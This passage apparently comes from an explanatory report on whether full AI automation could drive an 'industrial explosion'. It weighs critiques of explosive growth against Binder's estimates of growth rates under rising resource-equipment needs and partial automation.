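Many critics of explosive growth do not mention process times. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) argues that models of endless growth assume that each extra unit of capital adds as much output as the last. If returns fall even slightly, growth eventually slows. It also argues that ideas are getting harder to find, since American research productivity halves about every 13 years, and that producers need consumers to buy what they make. Its writer doubts that world output could ever keep growing by 30% a year, which would mean doubling every 2.6 years.

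Falling returns are a serious objection where the base depends on natural resources. Binder tests this by raising the amount of equipment that mines and oil wells need per unit of output. A fivefold rise lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.50 a year, and a twentyfold rise lowers it to 0.17, a doubling time of about four years. Most of that effect comes from oil and gas, which a base could replace, though this would slow its growth somewhat. He estimates that metals would need only 1.5 to 3 times as much equipment over the first several doublings.

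The argument about ideas applies to redesigned products, which need new research, not to copying today's factories. The argument about consumers concerns how fast people would choose to grow the economy. That choice could keep actual growth well below the rate the floor allows, but it would not change how fast the base could copy itself if its owners reinvested everything.

Vasco Grilo, a forum writer, reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder. He commented in September 2026 that the series shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little information about how likely it is. His comment is fair, because every figure in the series assumes full automation. *The AI Industrial Explosion* accepts that growth would be slow if full automation never came.

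Binder considers a world in which machines can do almost everything. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, workers freed from the other 19 could take it over, and production could grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before it ran short of workers. This assumes that the freed workers can learn the remaining jobs as fast as the industrial base grows.
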